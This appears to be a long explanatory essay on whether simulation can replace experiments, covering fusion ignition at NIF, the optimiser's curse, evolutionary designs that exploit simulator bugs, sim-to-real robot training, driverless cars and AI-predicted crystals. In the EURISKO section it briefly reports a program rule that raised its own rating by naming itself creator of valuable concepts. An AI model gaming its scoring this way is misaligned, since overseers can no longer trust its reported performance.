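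Scientists had reasons besides simulation to believe that ignition was possible. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* mentions a firm upper limit on the energy required, citing among other sources a 1988 newspaper report about secret underground tests in which American scientists had used x-rays from nuclear explosions to ignite capsules. Simulation gave scientists reason to think that a laser of affordable size could also do this, and they were right, although the first design was wrong.

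The gap between code and experiment also had some value, because it exposed errors in the codes. Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition* calls the mismatch a disappointment, but notes that the government built NIF expressly to validate the codes it uses for nuclear weapons.

I think the second reading is closer to the truth, with one large reservation. The codes were useful for explaining why one design should be more stable than another, and they predicted yields well once physicists had corrected them using shots of similar designs. But they were poor at predicting the first shots in a new energy range, and an AI would need accurate predictions of those shots to skip the experiments.

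A much faster thinker could still have saved years by suspecting the tent sooner, starting with a more stable design, or learning more from each shot. But according to Livermore's review, about half of the campaign's three years was spent installing and testing equipment, and better capsules took years of factory work. That time counts as experiment time in the speed-up formula, and faster thinking would not have shortened it much.

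Experts also overestimated how hard ignition would be. In July 2022, *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* put current estimates of the laser energy needed at roughly 5 to 10 MJ, depending on the model. Five months later, NIF achieved ignition with 2.05 MJ.

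## Designs and skills bred in simulators, and how they exploit simulator errors

The physicists at NIF used simulation to compare a fairly small number of targets. A program can also generate designs, score millions of them in a simulator and keep the best, which is how Drexler expected machines to do much of their engineering. One common method, the evolutionary algorithm, imitates animal breeding. The program starts with random designs, scores each one, discards the worst and makes slightly altered copies of the rest. It then repeats the process with the new designs, often for thousands of rounds. Engineers have bred a spacecraft antenna this way, and they train robots with related methods that reward successful movements in simulation.

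A design can score well because it is good or because a simulator error inflates its score. The program selects designs by score alone, so it keeps both kinds, and it encounters more simulator errors as it tries more designs.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose an engineer simulates three equally good designs. The simulator's errors are random and average to zero, with a standard deviation of one point. But the engineer picks the design with the highest score, and that score is on average 0.85 points too high. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The effect is smaller when the designs differ in quality, because the best one then often scores highest on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007) repeated this point in a correction, which they published because of an error in the simulation behind some of the paper's numbers.

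To see what happens in a large search, let the true values of the designs follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σt, and let the simulator's errors follow another with standard deviation σe. A score is the true value plus the error, so scores have a standard deviation of √(σt² + σe²). The highest of N scores is on average m(N) times that, where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. On average, only a fraction σt²/(σt² + σe²) of any score reflects the true value. Multiplying the two gives the expected true value of the winner:

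E = m(N) · σt² / √(σt² + σe²)

If the designs' true values and the simulator's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 designs has an average score of 4.58 and an average true value of 2.29, so half of its score is error. The highest-scoring of a million has an average true value of 3.44. With a perfect simulator, the best of 1,000 designs would average 3.24, and fewer than 60 designs would be enough to reach 2.29.

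With errors like these, a bigger search still finds better designs, although slowly. The result changes if the simulator sometimes makes enormous errors. Suppose one design in 10,000 triggers a bug that adds 20 points to its score, and these designs are otherwise no better or worse than the rest.

| Designs tried | True value of the winner, perfect simulator | Ordinary errors | Ordinary errors and the rare bug |
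|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 2.07 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 3.10 | 1.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 1.77 |

A search of 1,000 designs usually misses the bug. A search of 100,000 hits it about ten times, so the winner is in effect the highest-scoring of ten random designs. A search of a million does a little better because it has about a hundred such designs to choose from, but its winner is still worse than the one from the smallest search. Real results are probably worse than the table shows, because simulators tend to fail on extreme designs, and most extreme designs are bad.

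A distribution is heavy-tailed if very large values are much more common than in a bell curve. When the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, an extremely high score is nearly always due to a very large error. As the search grows, the expected true value of the top-scoring design then falls back towards that of a design picked at random. A faster computer makes this worse because it lets the search test more designs without reducing the errors.

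Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the scores with Bayesian statistics, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In the example with two equal standard deviations, the engineer would halve every score. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, mentions a similar paper that came out a year after theirs. Both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the whole set of estimates helps determine how far to shrink each one. Shrinking the scores prevents disappointment, but if they all shrink by the same fraction, the same design still ranks first. The correction improves the choice only when the engineer knows that some scores are less reliable than others, for example because nobody has built anything similar, and she needs measurements to know that.

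Testing real prototypes improves the choice. If the engineer builds the ten highest-scoring designs out of 1,000, measures them exactly and keeps the best, its true value averages about 3.0 instead of 2.29. With a hundred prototypes from a million designs, the average is about 4.6 instead of 3.44, close to what a perfect simulator would achieve. In the example with the bug, nearly all of the hundred prototypes would be designs that trigger it, but the engineer would see from the first few measurements that something was wrong. How well a search works therefore depends a good deal on how much a prototype costs.

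### EURISKO and the war game

Drexler's model for automated engineering was EURISKO, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat that won a national war-game tournament in 1981. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to design a fleet of up to 100 ships. A ship had about 50 adjustable features, such as armour, fuel and weapons, so no computer could try every combination.

Lenat explains in *EURISKO* that he gave the program 146 concepts from the rulebooks and a starting fleet of about twenty big ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the new version and the old one, and looked for rules that would explain the result, such as "more armour is better". It then used those rules to choose its next changes. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the program simulated about 10,000 battles. By Lenat's figures, these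 took 1,300 hours of computing, or about eight minutes per battle.

The winning fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Almost everyone else brought about twenty fast ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle the opponent sank 50 of EURISKO's ships and lost 19 of its own 20. The game's designers had analysed their own rules with a detailed mathematical model and concluded that a fleet of about twenty giant ships was best. EURISKO found a better fleet by simulating battles.

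Some of EURISKO's advantages came from loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit then left 100 and did no harm. It also included a tiny ship that hardly any weapon could hit, after a lifeboat happened to survive round after round of a simulated battle. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a very different fleet. Johnson reports that they then threatened to end the tournaments if it won a third time.

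Lenat wrote that little of what EURISKO had found would apply to real naval design. That did not matter in the tournament, because EURISKO's simulator followed the tournament's rules. The error σe was practically zero, so any loophole in the simulator also worked in the tournament. A naval engineer who bred warships with the same program would get a fleet that depended on the crew rule, which does not match how real crews work.

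There is also some doubt about how much credit the program deserves for the victory. Lenat reviewed the results every morning, removing bad rules and rewarding good ones. He credited himself with 60 percent of the win. In *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, an online discussion, one commenter suspects that even the remaining 40 percent is too much credit for EURISKO, since Lenat had a reason to promote it.

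Drexler noted that EURISKO had already invented electronic devices, and he expected similar programs to invent molecular machines. Lenat reported useful circuits, which he developed with a Stanford expert who judged how to build them in hardware. The program also proposed a memory cell that Lenat said engineers could build most efficiently on the surface of a Möbius strip. One of EURISKO's rules exploited the scoring system by finding the most valuable concepts in the program's memory and adding its own name to them as their creator, which raised its rating nearly to the maximum.

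### The antenna and the circuit

NASA's evolved antenna shows that a search in simulation can also produce a good physical object. The three satellites of the Space Technology 5 mission, each about half a metre across, needed antennas weighing less than 165 grams. A contractor had designed one by conventional methods, and Linden, Hornby and colleagues bred an alternative by computer.

Each design was a short list of instructions for building a wire, such as going forward a given distance or turning by a given angle. A simulator calculated how the antenna would perform, and the program scored it by multiplying several penalties together, one for reflecting too much of the transmitter's power back and others for sending too weak a signal in the directions that mattered. According to SpaceNews, the first design took about ten hours of computing.

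While engineers were testing that antenna for flight, NASA changed the mission's orbit. The satellites now had to send a signal straight up as well, which the first antenna could not do because the signals from its four identical arms cancelled out in that direction. Linden and colleagues changed the scoring, restricted the search to a single bent wire, and had a new antenna designed and built within a month. It passed its tests in a chamber that absorbs radio echoes and went into space on 22 March 2006. On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas was 93 percent efficient, compared with 38 percent for a pair of the contractor's. The evolved antenna also took about three person-months, compared with five for the conventional one.

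The simulator's errors were small because Maxwell's equations describe a metal wire in empty space almost perfectly, and a wire a few centimetres long takes little computing to simulate. The team also avoided shapes that would have made the errors larger. They gave up branching wires after finding that they could not make them precisely enough, a problem that simulating a perfect wire would not reveal. They still tested the antenna, but a prototype was a piece of bent wire and the test was quick. Linden and colleagues recommend the method for other fields where simulators are fast and accurate enough.

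In the 1990s, the British researcher Adrian Thompson bred circuits on a real chip instead of in a simulator. A computer could rearrange the chip's internal connections, and Thompson scored each circuit by how well it told a high-frequency signal from a low-frequency one. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that after 5,000 generations he had a circuit that worked perfectly, but that it performed worse when he switched off some parts of the chip that had no connection to the main circuit. Those parts had apparently been influencing it through a subtle electromagnetic effect. The circuit also relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip and worked only at the temperatures found in the laboratory.

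An ordinary circuit simulator treats a disconnected part as if it were absent, so it would have given Thompson's circuit a poor score, and a search in simulation would have discarded the design. Unmodelled physics can therefore lead a search to reject good designs as well as accept bad ones. Even on real hardware, though, a search can fit a design too closely to its test conditions. Thompson's program tested its circuits on one chip at one temperature, and it found a design that suited only those conditions. To get a circuit he could mass-produce, he would have had to score each candidate on several chips, some warm and some cold.

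### Simulator exploits

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes about surprising results from evolutionary algorithms. The collection shows how such results happen, but it is weak evidence of how often they do, because the researchers chose the best of 90 submissions.

In 1997 Robert Feldt bred control software for the cables that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect scores almost at once. The software was applying a force to the cable that was too large for the computer to store, so the stored number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no strain on the aircraft or its pilot. In reality the braking would have been disastrous.

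Karl Sims bred simulated creatures to swim. His simulator advanced in small time steps, and its errors were harmless at normal speeds but grew when something moved very fast. The search produced creatures that gained free energy from these errors by rapidly twitching small body parts. Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots, because their simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots made of fewer pieces. The search produced very small robots whose lower parts sank into the floor between steps. The simulator corrected this by pushing them out, and the robots slid along on the repeated pushes. Both are cases of unresolved physics, like the tent at NIF. The researchers had to notice the errors before they could greatly reduce them with shorter time steps.

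In the example closest to Drexler's plan, William Punch and a group of physicists wanted to find new carbon molecules similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 carbon atoms. The physicists had a well-tested formula for the forces between carbon atoms, and Punch's program searched for arrangements with the lowest energy. The program put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists changed the formula to rule this out, but the program found another impossible arrangement with a very low energy, and they ended the collaboration. The formula had presumably worked for the arrangements that physicists normally study, but the program could also try others.

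Some failures in the collection came from a badly specified goal rather than a faulty simulator. When Sims rewarded his creatures for moving fast over land, he got tall, stiff ones that fell over. Another program designed a set of lenses that beat earlier solutions by a factor of two, but one of the lenses was over 20 metres thick.

An intelligent AI would probably catch the absurd designs, since people spotted nearly all of these mistakes as soon as they looked at the design. It could also put the errors to use. Feldt's work led to new ways of finding software bugs, and Lehman and colleagues argue that such searches can help researchers repair their simulators. But an AI would be less likely to notice an error that makes a sensible-looking design seem 5 percent better than it is, because neither the design nor its score would look suspicious. The aerodynamic programs that overestimated maximum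 lift made errors of this kind, and a search for the wing with the highest computed lift would tend to choose wings whose lift was most overestimated.

### Robots trained in randomised simulators

Robot researchers have the most practical experience with the gap between simulation and reality. They usually want to breed a skill rather than an object. A neural network controls a simulated robot, a program rewards it for success, and the network gradually changes until it performs well. The researchers then copy the network into a real robot.

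In 2018 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block to a requested position, then to another, until it dropped the block or ran out of time. A network trained in a single, unvarying simulator had a median of zero successes in a row on the real hand. The researchers then varied the friction, the weight of the block, the strength of the motors, the delays and much else from one simulated trial to the next, and the median rose to 13.

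The following year OpenAI taught the hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and the network turned them with the fingers of one hand. OpenAI's software automatically widened the range of variation each time the network mastered the current range. The network practised for about 13,000 simulated years. On the real hand, it succeeded 60 percent of the time with a moderately scrambled cube, which took 15 turns to solve, and 20 percent of the time with the hardest scrambles, which took 26. In Understanding AI, Lee accepts this as a real success for simulation, with significant caveats, and argues that the approach becomes much harder as tasks get more complex.

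Randomising the simulator works because a trick that depends on one particular error fails in most versions and so earns little reward. If the range is wide enough, the real world is also likely to resemble a version the network trained on. A network with some memory can also adapt. After moving the cube for a few moments, OpenAI's network could adjust to how slippery or heavy the cube seemed.

The formula for the optimiser's curse shows the limits of the first effect. The simulator's error has one part that varies between the randomised versions and another that they all share. Averaging the score over K versions divides the variance of the first part by K but does not change the second. In the earlier example, if each part accounts for half of the error variance, averaging over very many versions raises the expected true value of the best of 1,000 designs from 2.29 to 2.65. Randomising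 gains nothing if all the versions share the whole error.

Shared errors come from effects that nobody put into the simulator. Simulating the Millennium Bridge with a thousand different crowds would not have revealed the sway if none of the simulated walkers reacted to the deck's movement. Randomising can also hurt performance. A network that must cope with every possible friction may move more cautiously than one trained for the actual friction, and it may not learn the task at all if the range is too wide. Researchers need some measurements to choose a sensible range.

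Many teams therefore use real data to correct the simulator. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues did this in 2023 with Swift, a racing drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. They trained it in simulation, flew it, measured how its real motion and camera readings differed from the simulated ones, and trained it again in a simulator that included those differences. A small amount of flying thus replaced much more practice in the air. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, also trained in simulation, beat three former champions in a competition in Abu Dhabi and reached about 96 kilometres per hour. Later that year Zhi Su and colleagues reported in *HITTER* that their humanoid robot had sustained a 106-shot table-tennis rally with a person, using cameras placed around the room.

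A robot can also finish its training in the real world. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot for which Antoine Cully and colleagues bred thousands of gaits in simulation. When the researchers damaged one of its legs, the gaits' simulated scores were no longer accurate. The robot tried a few gaits, used the results to judge which others were promising, and in less than two minutes found one that worked. This is similar to the engineer building and testing her ten best designs, except that each test took seconds and a failure cost nothing.

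These results are good evidence that simulation can replace most of the practice needed for a physical skill, but weaker evidence about designing machines. A drone measures its position many times a second and corrects its course, so it can tolerate some error in how the simulator models air, whereas a turbine blade that turns out to be too thin cannot change its shape. The drone's designers could also crash it a few times cheaply.

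### Driverless cars

Driving is a harder test than table tennis because other people are part of the simulation. By 2021, software from Waymo, the taxi company in Lee's argument, had driven about 25,000 times as far in simulation as a typical American drives in a lifetime. Yet when Lee wrote, Waymo's cars still had trouble with unusual traffic and with following directions from police officers and firefighters, and they did not carry passengers on freeways. He thought the first two problems persisted because they were hard to simulate. A realistic simulation of a police officer directing traffic would have to include the officer's decisions, and nobody can simulate a human brain.

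Waymo lifted the freeway limit in November 2025, when it began taking the public on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Lee's doubt that the software was superhuman also looks weaker, at least for safety. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver, up to January 2025, with the record of human drivers in the same cities. The driverless cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury. Waymo made this comparison itself, and such crashes are rare enough that the exact percentage is uncertain.

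It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from simulation. By early 2026 Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles on public roads with nobody at the wheel, so it had far more real data than in 2021. In February 2026 it also announced a new simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from large amounts of video to generate interactive scenes. Waymo uses the simulator to create situations its cars have hardly ever met, including a tornado and an elephant on the road. This partly answers Lee, because video from elsewhere can supply some of the data that Waymo's cars have not collected. But a generated elephant only has to look and move plausibly to be useful for practice, and nobody can check it against a Waymo car's encounters with real elephants.

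Unusual traffic remained a problem. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets and blocked other vehicles. Waymo's cars had handled dark traffic lights before by treating them as four-way stops, but this time they met a great many at once. In the same month Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported at least 19 such cases. Stopped school buses are common in America, the law about them is clear, and a programmer could easily put one in a simulator.

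## Crystals predicted by computer and made in the laboratory

Crystals are much easier to simulate than traffic because their atoms repeat in a regular pattern, so a program needs to calculate only one small block of them. Density functional theory (DFT), the approximate quantum method that chemists also use for molecular machines, can usually do this within hours. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that it had found 2.2 million new crystals with the help of such calculations. On the same day, researchers in Berkeley, California, reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Chemists soon disputed both claims, which had suggested that computers could invent materials by the million and robots could make more than two a day.

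### How a program judges stability

A crystal is stable if its atoms cannot lower their energy by regrouping into other crystals. Take two metals, A and B, and count the energy of each pure metal as zero. Suppose they form a known compound, AB, with an energy of −400 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, and a program proposes another compound, A₃B, with −150 meV per atom. A₃B has less energy than the separate metals, so it might look stable. But its four atoms could also regroup into one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A, with an average energy of

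(2 × (−400) + 2 × 0) / 4 = −200 meV per atom

A₃B has 50 meV per atom more energy than this mixture, so it will tend to break up. On a graph of energy against composition, the stable crystals are the lowest points, and the straight lines joining them form the convex hull. A₃B is 50 meV per atom above the hull. The method also works for three or more elements, but the graph has more dimensions.

If the calculation had given −230 meV for A₃B, the compound would have been on the hull, with a margin of 30 meV. But suppose somebody then calculates A₂B and gets −320 meV. A₃B could break down into one unit of A₂B and one atom of A, with an average of −240 meV, so A₃B would be 10 meV above the new hull. A program can therefore rate a crystal as stable because nobody has calculated the crystals it would turn into.

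A margin of 30 meV is also small compared with the errors in the calculation. *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical error of a DFT formation energy at tens of meV per atom, about as large as the margin by which most compounds are stable. Public databases of calculated crystals often conflict. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 compounds that appear in more than one database and found that 14 were below the hull in one database and above it in another.

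### Why heat changes the answer

The energies on the hull apply at absolute zero, but chemists make most inorganic crystals in furnaces. There, the atoms tend towards the arrangement with the lowest free energy,

F = E − TS

where E is the energy, T the temperature above absolute zero, and S the entropy, which grows with the number of ways the atoms can arrange themselves. The databases assume that each element has its own places in the crystal. In reality, two similar elements often share the same places at random, and chemists call such a crystal disordered. If two elements share half of all the places in equal amounts, the mixing lowers the free energy by ½kT ln 2 per atom, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000°C that is about 38 meV per atom. Unless the orderly arrangement saves more energy than this, the disordered one wins. It may have different properties from the predicted crystal,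 and somebody may already have made it.

Chemists cannot work out from the hull how to make a crystal, even a stable one. Barium titanate, a ceramic used in capacitors, is comfortably on the hull, and manufacturers often make it from barium carbonate and titanium dioxide. According to Pires and colleagues, these two powders would not react at absolute zero. The reaction needs heat because the carbonate has to give off carbon dioxide, and the entropy of the escaping gas drives the process. The barium oxide left behind then reacts with barium titanate that has already formed to make an unwanted compound, which has to react with the remaining titanium dioxide before the product is pure.

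Pires and colleagues compared their calculations with thousands of published recipes. In 95 percent of the recipes that release a gas, the products appeared to have more energy than the ingredients at absolute zero. Choosing the reaction that releases the most energy did worse than chance at picking the ingredients chemists had used, because such reactions involve ingredients like reactive metals and peroxides, which nobody handles in air.

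The hull is still useful for ruling candidates out. Of the compounds in those recipes that chemists had made by heating solids together, 59 percent were on the hull and 92 percent were within 50 meV of it. A crystal far above the hull is therefore unlikely to be makeable, though there are exceptions. Diamond has a higher energy than graphite at ordinary pressure but lasts indefinitely because its atoms cannot easily rearrange.

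### GNoME's 2.2 million candidates

DeepMind's program GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) searches for crystals on the hull. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways the program generates candidates. The first replaces some or all of the atoms of one element in a known crystal with another element, and it produced more than a billion candidates. The second starts from a chemical formula alone and tries 100 random arrangements of the atoms.

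DFT would have been far too slow for a billion crystals, so the team trained neural networks to approximate its results, starting with data on about 69,000 materials. The team ran DFT calculations only on the candidates the networks rated as promising, added the results to the training data, and repeated the process. After six rounds, DFT calculations confirmed more than 80 percent of the candidates chosen by the first method, up from less than 6 percent at the start. For the second method, the rate rose from less than 3 percent to 33 percent. The rate in earlier searches was about 1 percent.

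This is an enormous saving in computing, but the hit rates only compare one calculation with another, and both calculations assume absolute zero.

The figure of 2.2 million counts the structures that were stable compared with crystals already in the databases. Many of them competed with each other, as A₂B competed with A₃B, and only 381,000 remained on the hull once the team had included all the new structures. The new structures also pushed at least 5,000 older entries off the hull. By the team's count, GNoME raised the number of known computationally stable crystals from 48,000 to 421,000. Merchant and colleagues acknowledge that future discoveries could displace some of theirs in the same way.

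DeepMind was less careful in its announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), which described all 2.2 million structures as new crystals. Berkeley Lab added 380,000 of the structures to its public database, the Materials Project, and said only that the researchers predicted these to be stable and that this made them potentially useful.

The best laboratory evidence for GNoME is that 736 of its structures matched crystals that other scientists had made independently. The team had started from databases as they stood in March 2021, so the matches show that GNoME can predict real crystals that were not in its data. The matches amount to about 0.2 percent of the 381,000, but hardly anybody had tried to make the rest, so this is not a success rate and does not show how many of the others are mistakes. When the team recalculated some of the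 energies with a more accurate version of DFT, about 84 percent of the crystals with two or three elements were still stable.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of predictions that were at once credible, novel and useful. Both are experimental chemists with decades of experience making new compounds. They read 250 of the entries that DeepMind had published in the most detail, then picked ten at random from the full list of 384,870.

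Some of the entries were chemically strange. One compound of terbium, samarium and fluorine had 30 fluorine atoms for every two metal atoms, with many of the fluorine atoms paired up as molecules of fluorine gas inside the crystal. About 42,000 entries, or 11 percent of the list, were impractical because they contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. Actinium is also scarce, since a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it.

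Cheetham and Seshadri's main objection concerned disorder. GNoME often gave separate places to metals that are nearly identical chemically, such as terbium and samarium, which in a real crystal would almost certainly share places at random. Separating them makes a crystal less symmetrical, and the effect is visible across the whole list. The four most common types of symmetry in the list, which account for about a third of its entries, all lack a centre, meaning that the crystal looks different when turned inside out through a point. Among the 24 most common types in the main database of real crystals, only one lacks a centre, and it accounts for 1 percent of entries.

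Each of the ten randomly chosen entries also had a recognisable relative among known crystals, usually a more symmetrical one. Ten is a small sample, but ten out of ten would be unlikely if fewer than about three quarters of the list had such relatives.

A prediction can still be useful when the crystal has a known relative. Cheetham and Seshadri say that most breakthroughs in materials have come from exploring compounds that chemists already had, and that a new combination of elements in a familiar structure could have valuable properties. They were impressed that GNoME had found a new member of a well-known family of alloys. Disorder is a more serious problem for the claim, because it means that the predicted crystal would not form. DFT calculations at absolute zero leave out the stabilizing effect of mixing, so a search can turn one known disordered crystal into many supposedly new ones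 by arranging its atoms in different orderly patterns. This resembles the exploits that evolutionary algorithms find in faulty simulators.

### The A-Lab's seventeen days

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, was an attempt to make predicted crystals as fast as computers could propose them. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) claimed 41 successes from 58 targets in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. They later corrected the paper to 36 successes from 57 and retitled it *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

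The team chose the targets from the Materials Project and checked them against DeepMind's calculations. They wanted compounds that were within 10 meV of the hull, absent from the main database of real crystals, and stable in air, because the robots would expose them to it. That left 146 candidates, and the laboratory could easily get ingredients for 57 of them.

For each target, a program proposed up to five recipes by looking for similar compounds among 33,343 recipes extracted from the scientific literature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours in one of four furnaces, ground up the result and measured how it scattered x-rays. Other programs used the x-ray pattern to work out what the sample contained. If less than half of it was the target, a planning program suggested new ingredients, using a growing record of which pairs of solids react. For some targets,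 the program could skip up to 80 percent of the possible recipes because it could infer their results from this record.

The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and 30 percent of them produced their target. Most of the successful recipes were modelled on the literature. Szymanski and colleagues found no clear relationship between a target's calculated stability and whether the robots could make it. Of the 17 clear failures, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. The researchers made two of these targets by regrinding the samples by hand and heating them to a higher temperature, which the robots could not do. In three other cases the DFT energies were probably wrong, so no recipe would have worked.

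In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the x-ray patterns of all the claimed products, including the two made only after manual intervention, and concluded that none was a new material. About two thirds were probably known disordered compounds. In other cases, a mixture of known substances explained the pattern better than the target did, or the A-Lab had made the right compound but someone else had already reported it.

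The mistake was easy to make because an orderly crystal produces only a few x-ray peaks that its disordered version lacks, and these are weak when the two elements have similar numbers of electrons. For iron and cobalt in one structure, Di Gianluca and colleagues calculate that the extra peaks would be at most 0.04 percent as strong as the main one. A program that checks only whether the pattern fits the target will often find a match even when the crystal is disordered. Leeman and colleagues argue that a claim of a new material also requires ruling out every known material that might plausibly have formed, but the Materials Project contains no disordered crystals to compare with.

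Szymanski and colleagues replied in an *Author Correction* that they had used "new" to mean new to their prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They had also rechecked the patterns by hand, and stood by 36 of 40 identifications but called the other four inconclusive. They removed one further compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. In the corrected paper, they count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, and say that earlier scientists had reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

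Both sides could be right about many samples. The A-Lab may have made a disordered version of its target, which it counts as a success and Leeman and colleagues count as an old material. The run was impressive as a test of robotics, since the software did not start from the existing recipes for these compounds, but it was a much weaker test of prediction. If chemists had already made most of the targets in some form, those targets were known to be possible, and the 63 percent success rate probably overstates how often the lab would succeed with compounds that nobody has made.

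### Later tests

Microsoft's MatterGen, published in *Nature* in 2025, generates crystals directly. It starts from randomly placed atoms and adjusts them step by step until they form a plausible crystal. Users can request a particular property. In one test, the researchers requested a stiffness of 200 gigapascals and had a laboratory make one of the suggestions, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Its measured stiffness was 169 gigapascals, about 15 percent below the request. But the tantalum and chromium were disordered, and Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that other chemists had made this disordered compound in 1971, so it was not new.

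Di Gianluca and colleagues ran a stricter test. They picked 34 three-element compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so, and tried to make them by melting the ingredients together in an electric arc. They counted a prediction as a full success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. They also collected results from earlier tests, including one by Gautier and colleagues on a single family of compounds, one by Narayan and colleagues on sulfides and selenides, and one by Prein and colleagues on database predictions.

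| Test | Compounds attempted | Formed | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Szymanski and colleagues (A-Lab, corrected) | 57 | 36, including disordered versions | none, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8, including two less stable structures | 3 |

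Of the 26 compounds that did not form in the Florida group's experiment, at least ten came out as disordered versions of the predicted crystals, and eleven separated into other substances. Arc melting is quick, and a slower method might have produced a few more of the predicted compounds. Two of the disordered samples stayed disordered after a week at 1,000°C.

Gautier and colleagues did so much better partly because they searched a family of compounds that chemists understand well. They also calculated the competing crystals for each system themselves and chose targets with large margins. Their six purest products were at least 130 meV per atom below the hull, about five times the typical margin of the compounds that formed in the Florida experiment. A margin that large can absorb both an ordinary DFT error and the entropy of mixing.

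Better screening might also help. Di Gianluca and colleagues looked back at their 34 targets and applied three criteria: the compound had to be below the hull in one of the databases, a neural network had to give it less than a 20 percent chance of disorder, and its structure had to be stable under its calculated vibrations. Eleven targets met all three criteria, and eight of them formed, while none of the other 23 did. The checks take little computing, which is encouraging for simulation. But the researchers found the criteria after seeing the results, so the success rate will probably be lower in the next batch. The network also learned to predict disorder by training on crystals that people had already made.

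### From a crystal to a product

Software now does much of the work of finding candidate crystals, and it has begun to help plan how to make them. Pires and colleagues gave a commercial AI agent access to Alexandria, a database of about 15 million DFT calculations, and to a table of 17.4 billion possible reactions between stable compounds. They asked it for a new solar-cell material that somebody could make. In under five minutes it chose a compound of strontium, zinc and phosphorus, proposed a furnace schedule, ruled out crucibles that would react with the product, and warned that zinc might boil away. Without the table of reactions, it found a candidate but had no calculated recipe.

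Nobody has tested these recipes in a laboratory, and each answer came from a single run. Even if the recipes work, the time saved depends on how long the laboratory work takes. Pires and colleagues say that such planning can take a researcher days and that verifying a synthesis often takes weeks. If planning takes three days and laboratory work takes three weeks, an agent that plans in five minutes makes the whole job only about 1.14 times faster. The A-Lab speeds up the laboratory work by running many recipes with little human help.

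Investors seem to agree that laboratory work takes most of the time. Periodic Labs, co-founded by Ekin Dogus Cubuk of the GNoME team, announced $300 million of funding in September 2025 to combine AI with robotic experiments. That December, DeepMind announced plans for an automated materials laboratory in Britain. These announcements concern funding and plans, and are not evidence that either organisation can produce useful materials faster.

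Simulators can also narrow down which materials chemists make and measure, although a more accurate simulation sometimes corrects an earlier estimate. When the researchers asked the agent for a solar material that is stable in air, it proposed a compound with an estimated band gap of 1.0 to 1.6 eV and recommended a more accurate calculation before any experiment. That calculation gave 0.98 eV, too low for a good solar cell, which saved a laboratory wasted work. Networks trained on GNoME's data can similarly pick out solids that might conduct lithium ions well enough for a battery, without a long DFT simulation of each one.

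These calculations usually assume a perfect crystal, while real samples contain missing atoms, impurities and boundaries between grains. *Accelerating Materials Development via Automation, Machine Learning, and High-Performance Computing* (2018) recommends looking for classes of material that tolerate defects. Its example is the lead-halide perovskites. Scientists discovered by accident that these materials were useful in solar cells, and the materials reached high performance with far less research than older thin films needed.

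Large-scale production is harder to simulate. The A-Lab makes a few grams of powder at a time, while a factory might need tonnes. A large batch heats less evenly than a small one, so a side reaction that hardly mattered in a crucible can spoil the product. Engineers can model the flow of heat in a furnace, but they also need measured reaction rates for the new compound, and databases of energies at absolute zero don't contain them.

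Durability takes time to test. An electric car charged twice a week for ten years goes through about a thousand charges. If a test cell takes two hours to charge and discharge, a thousand cycles take nearly three months. A laboratory can test a thousand cells at once, but that doesn't shorten the wait for the first result unless the early cycles reliably predict the later ones. Calculations can miss even simple kinds of decay. The reaction table used by Pires and colleagues wrongly predicted that strontium sulfide would not react with water. The agent noticed the error, reported that its own compound's resistance to moisture was unknown, and suggested soaking a sample.

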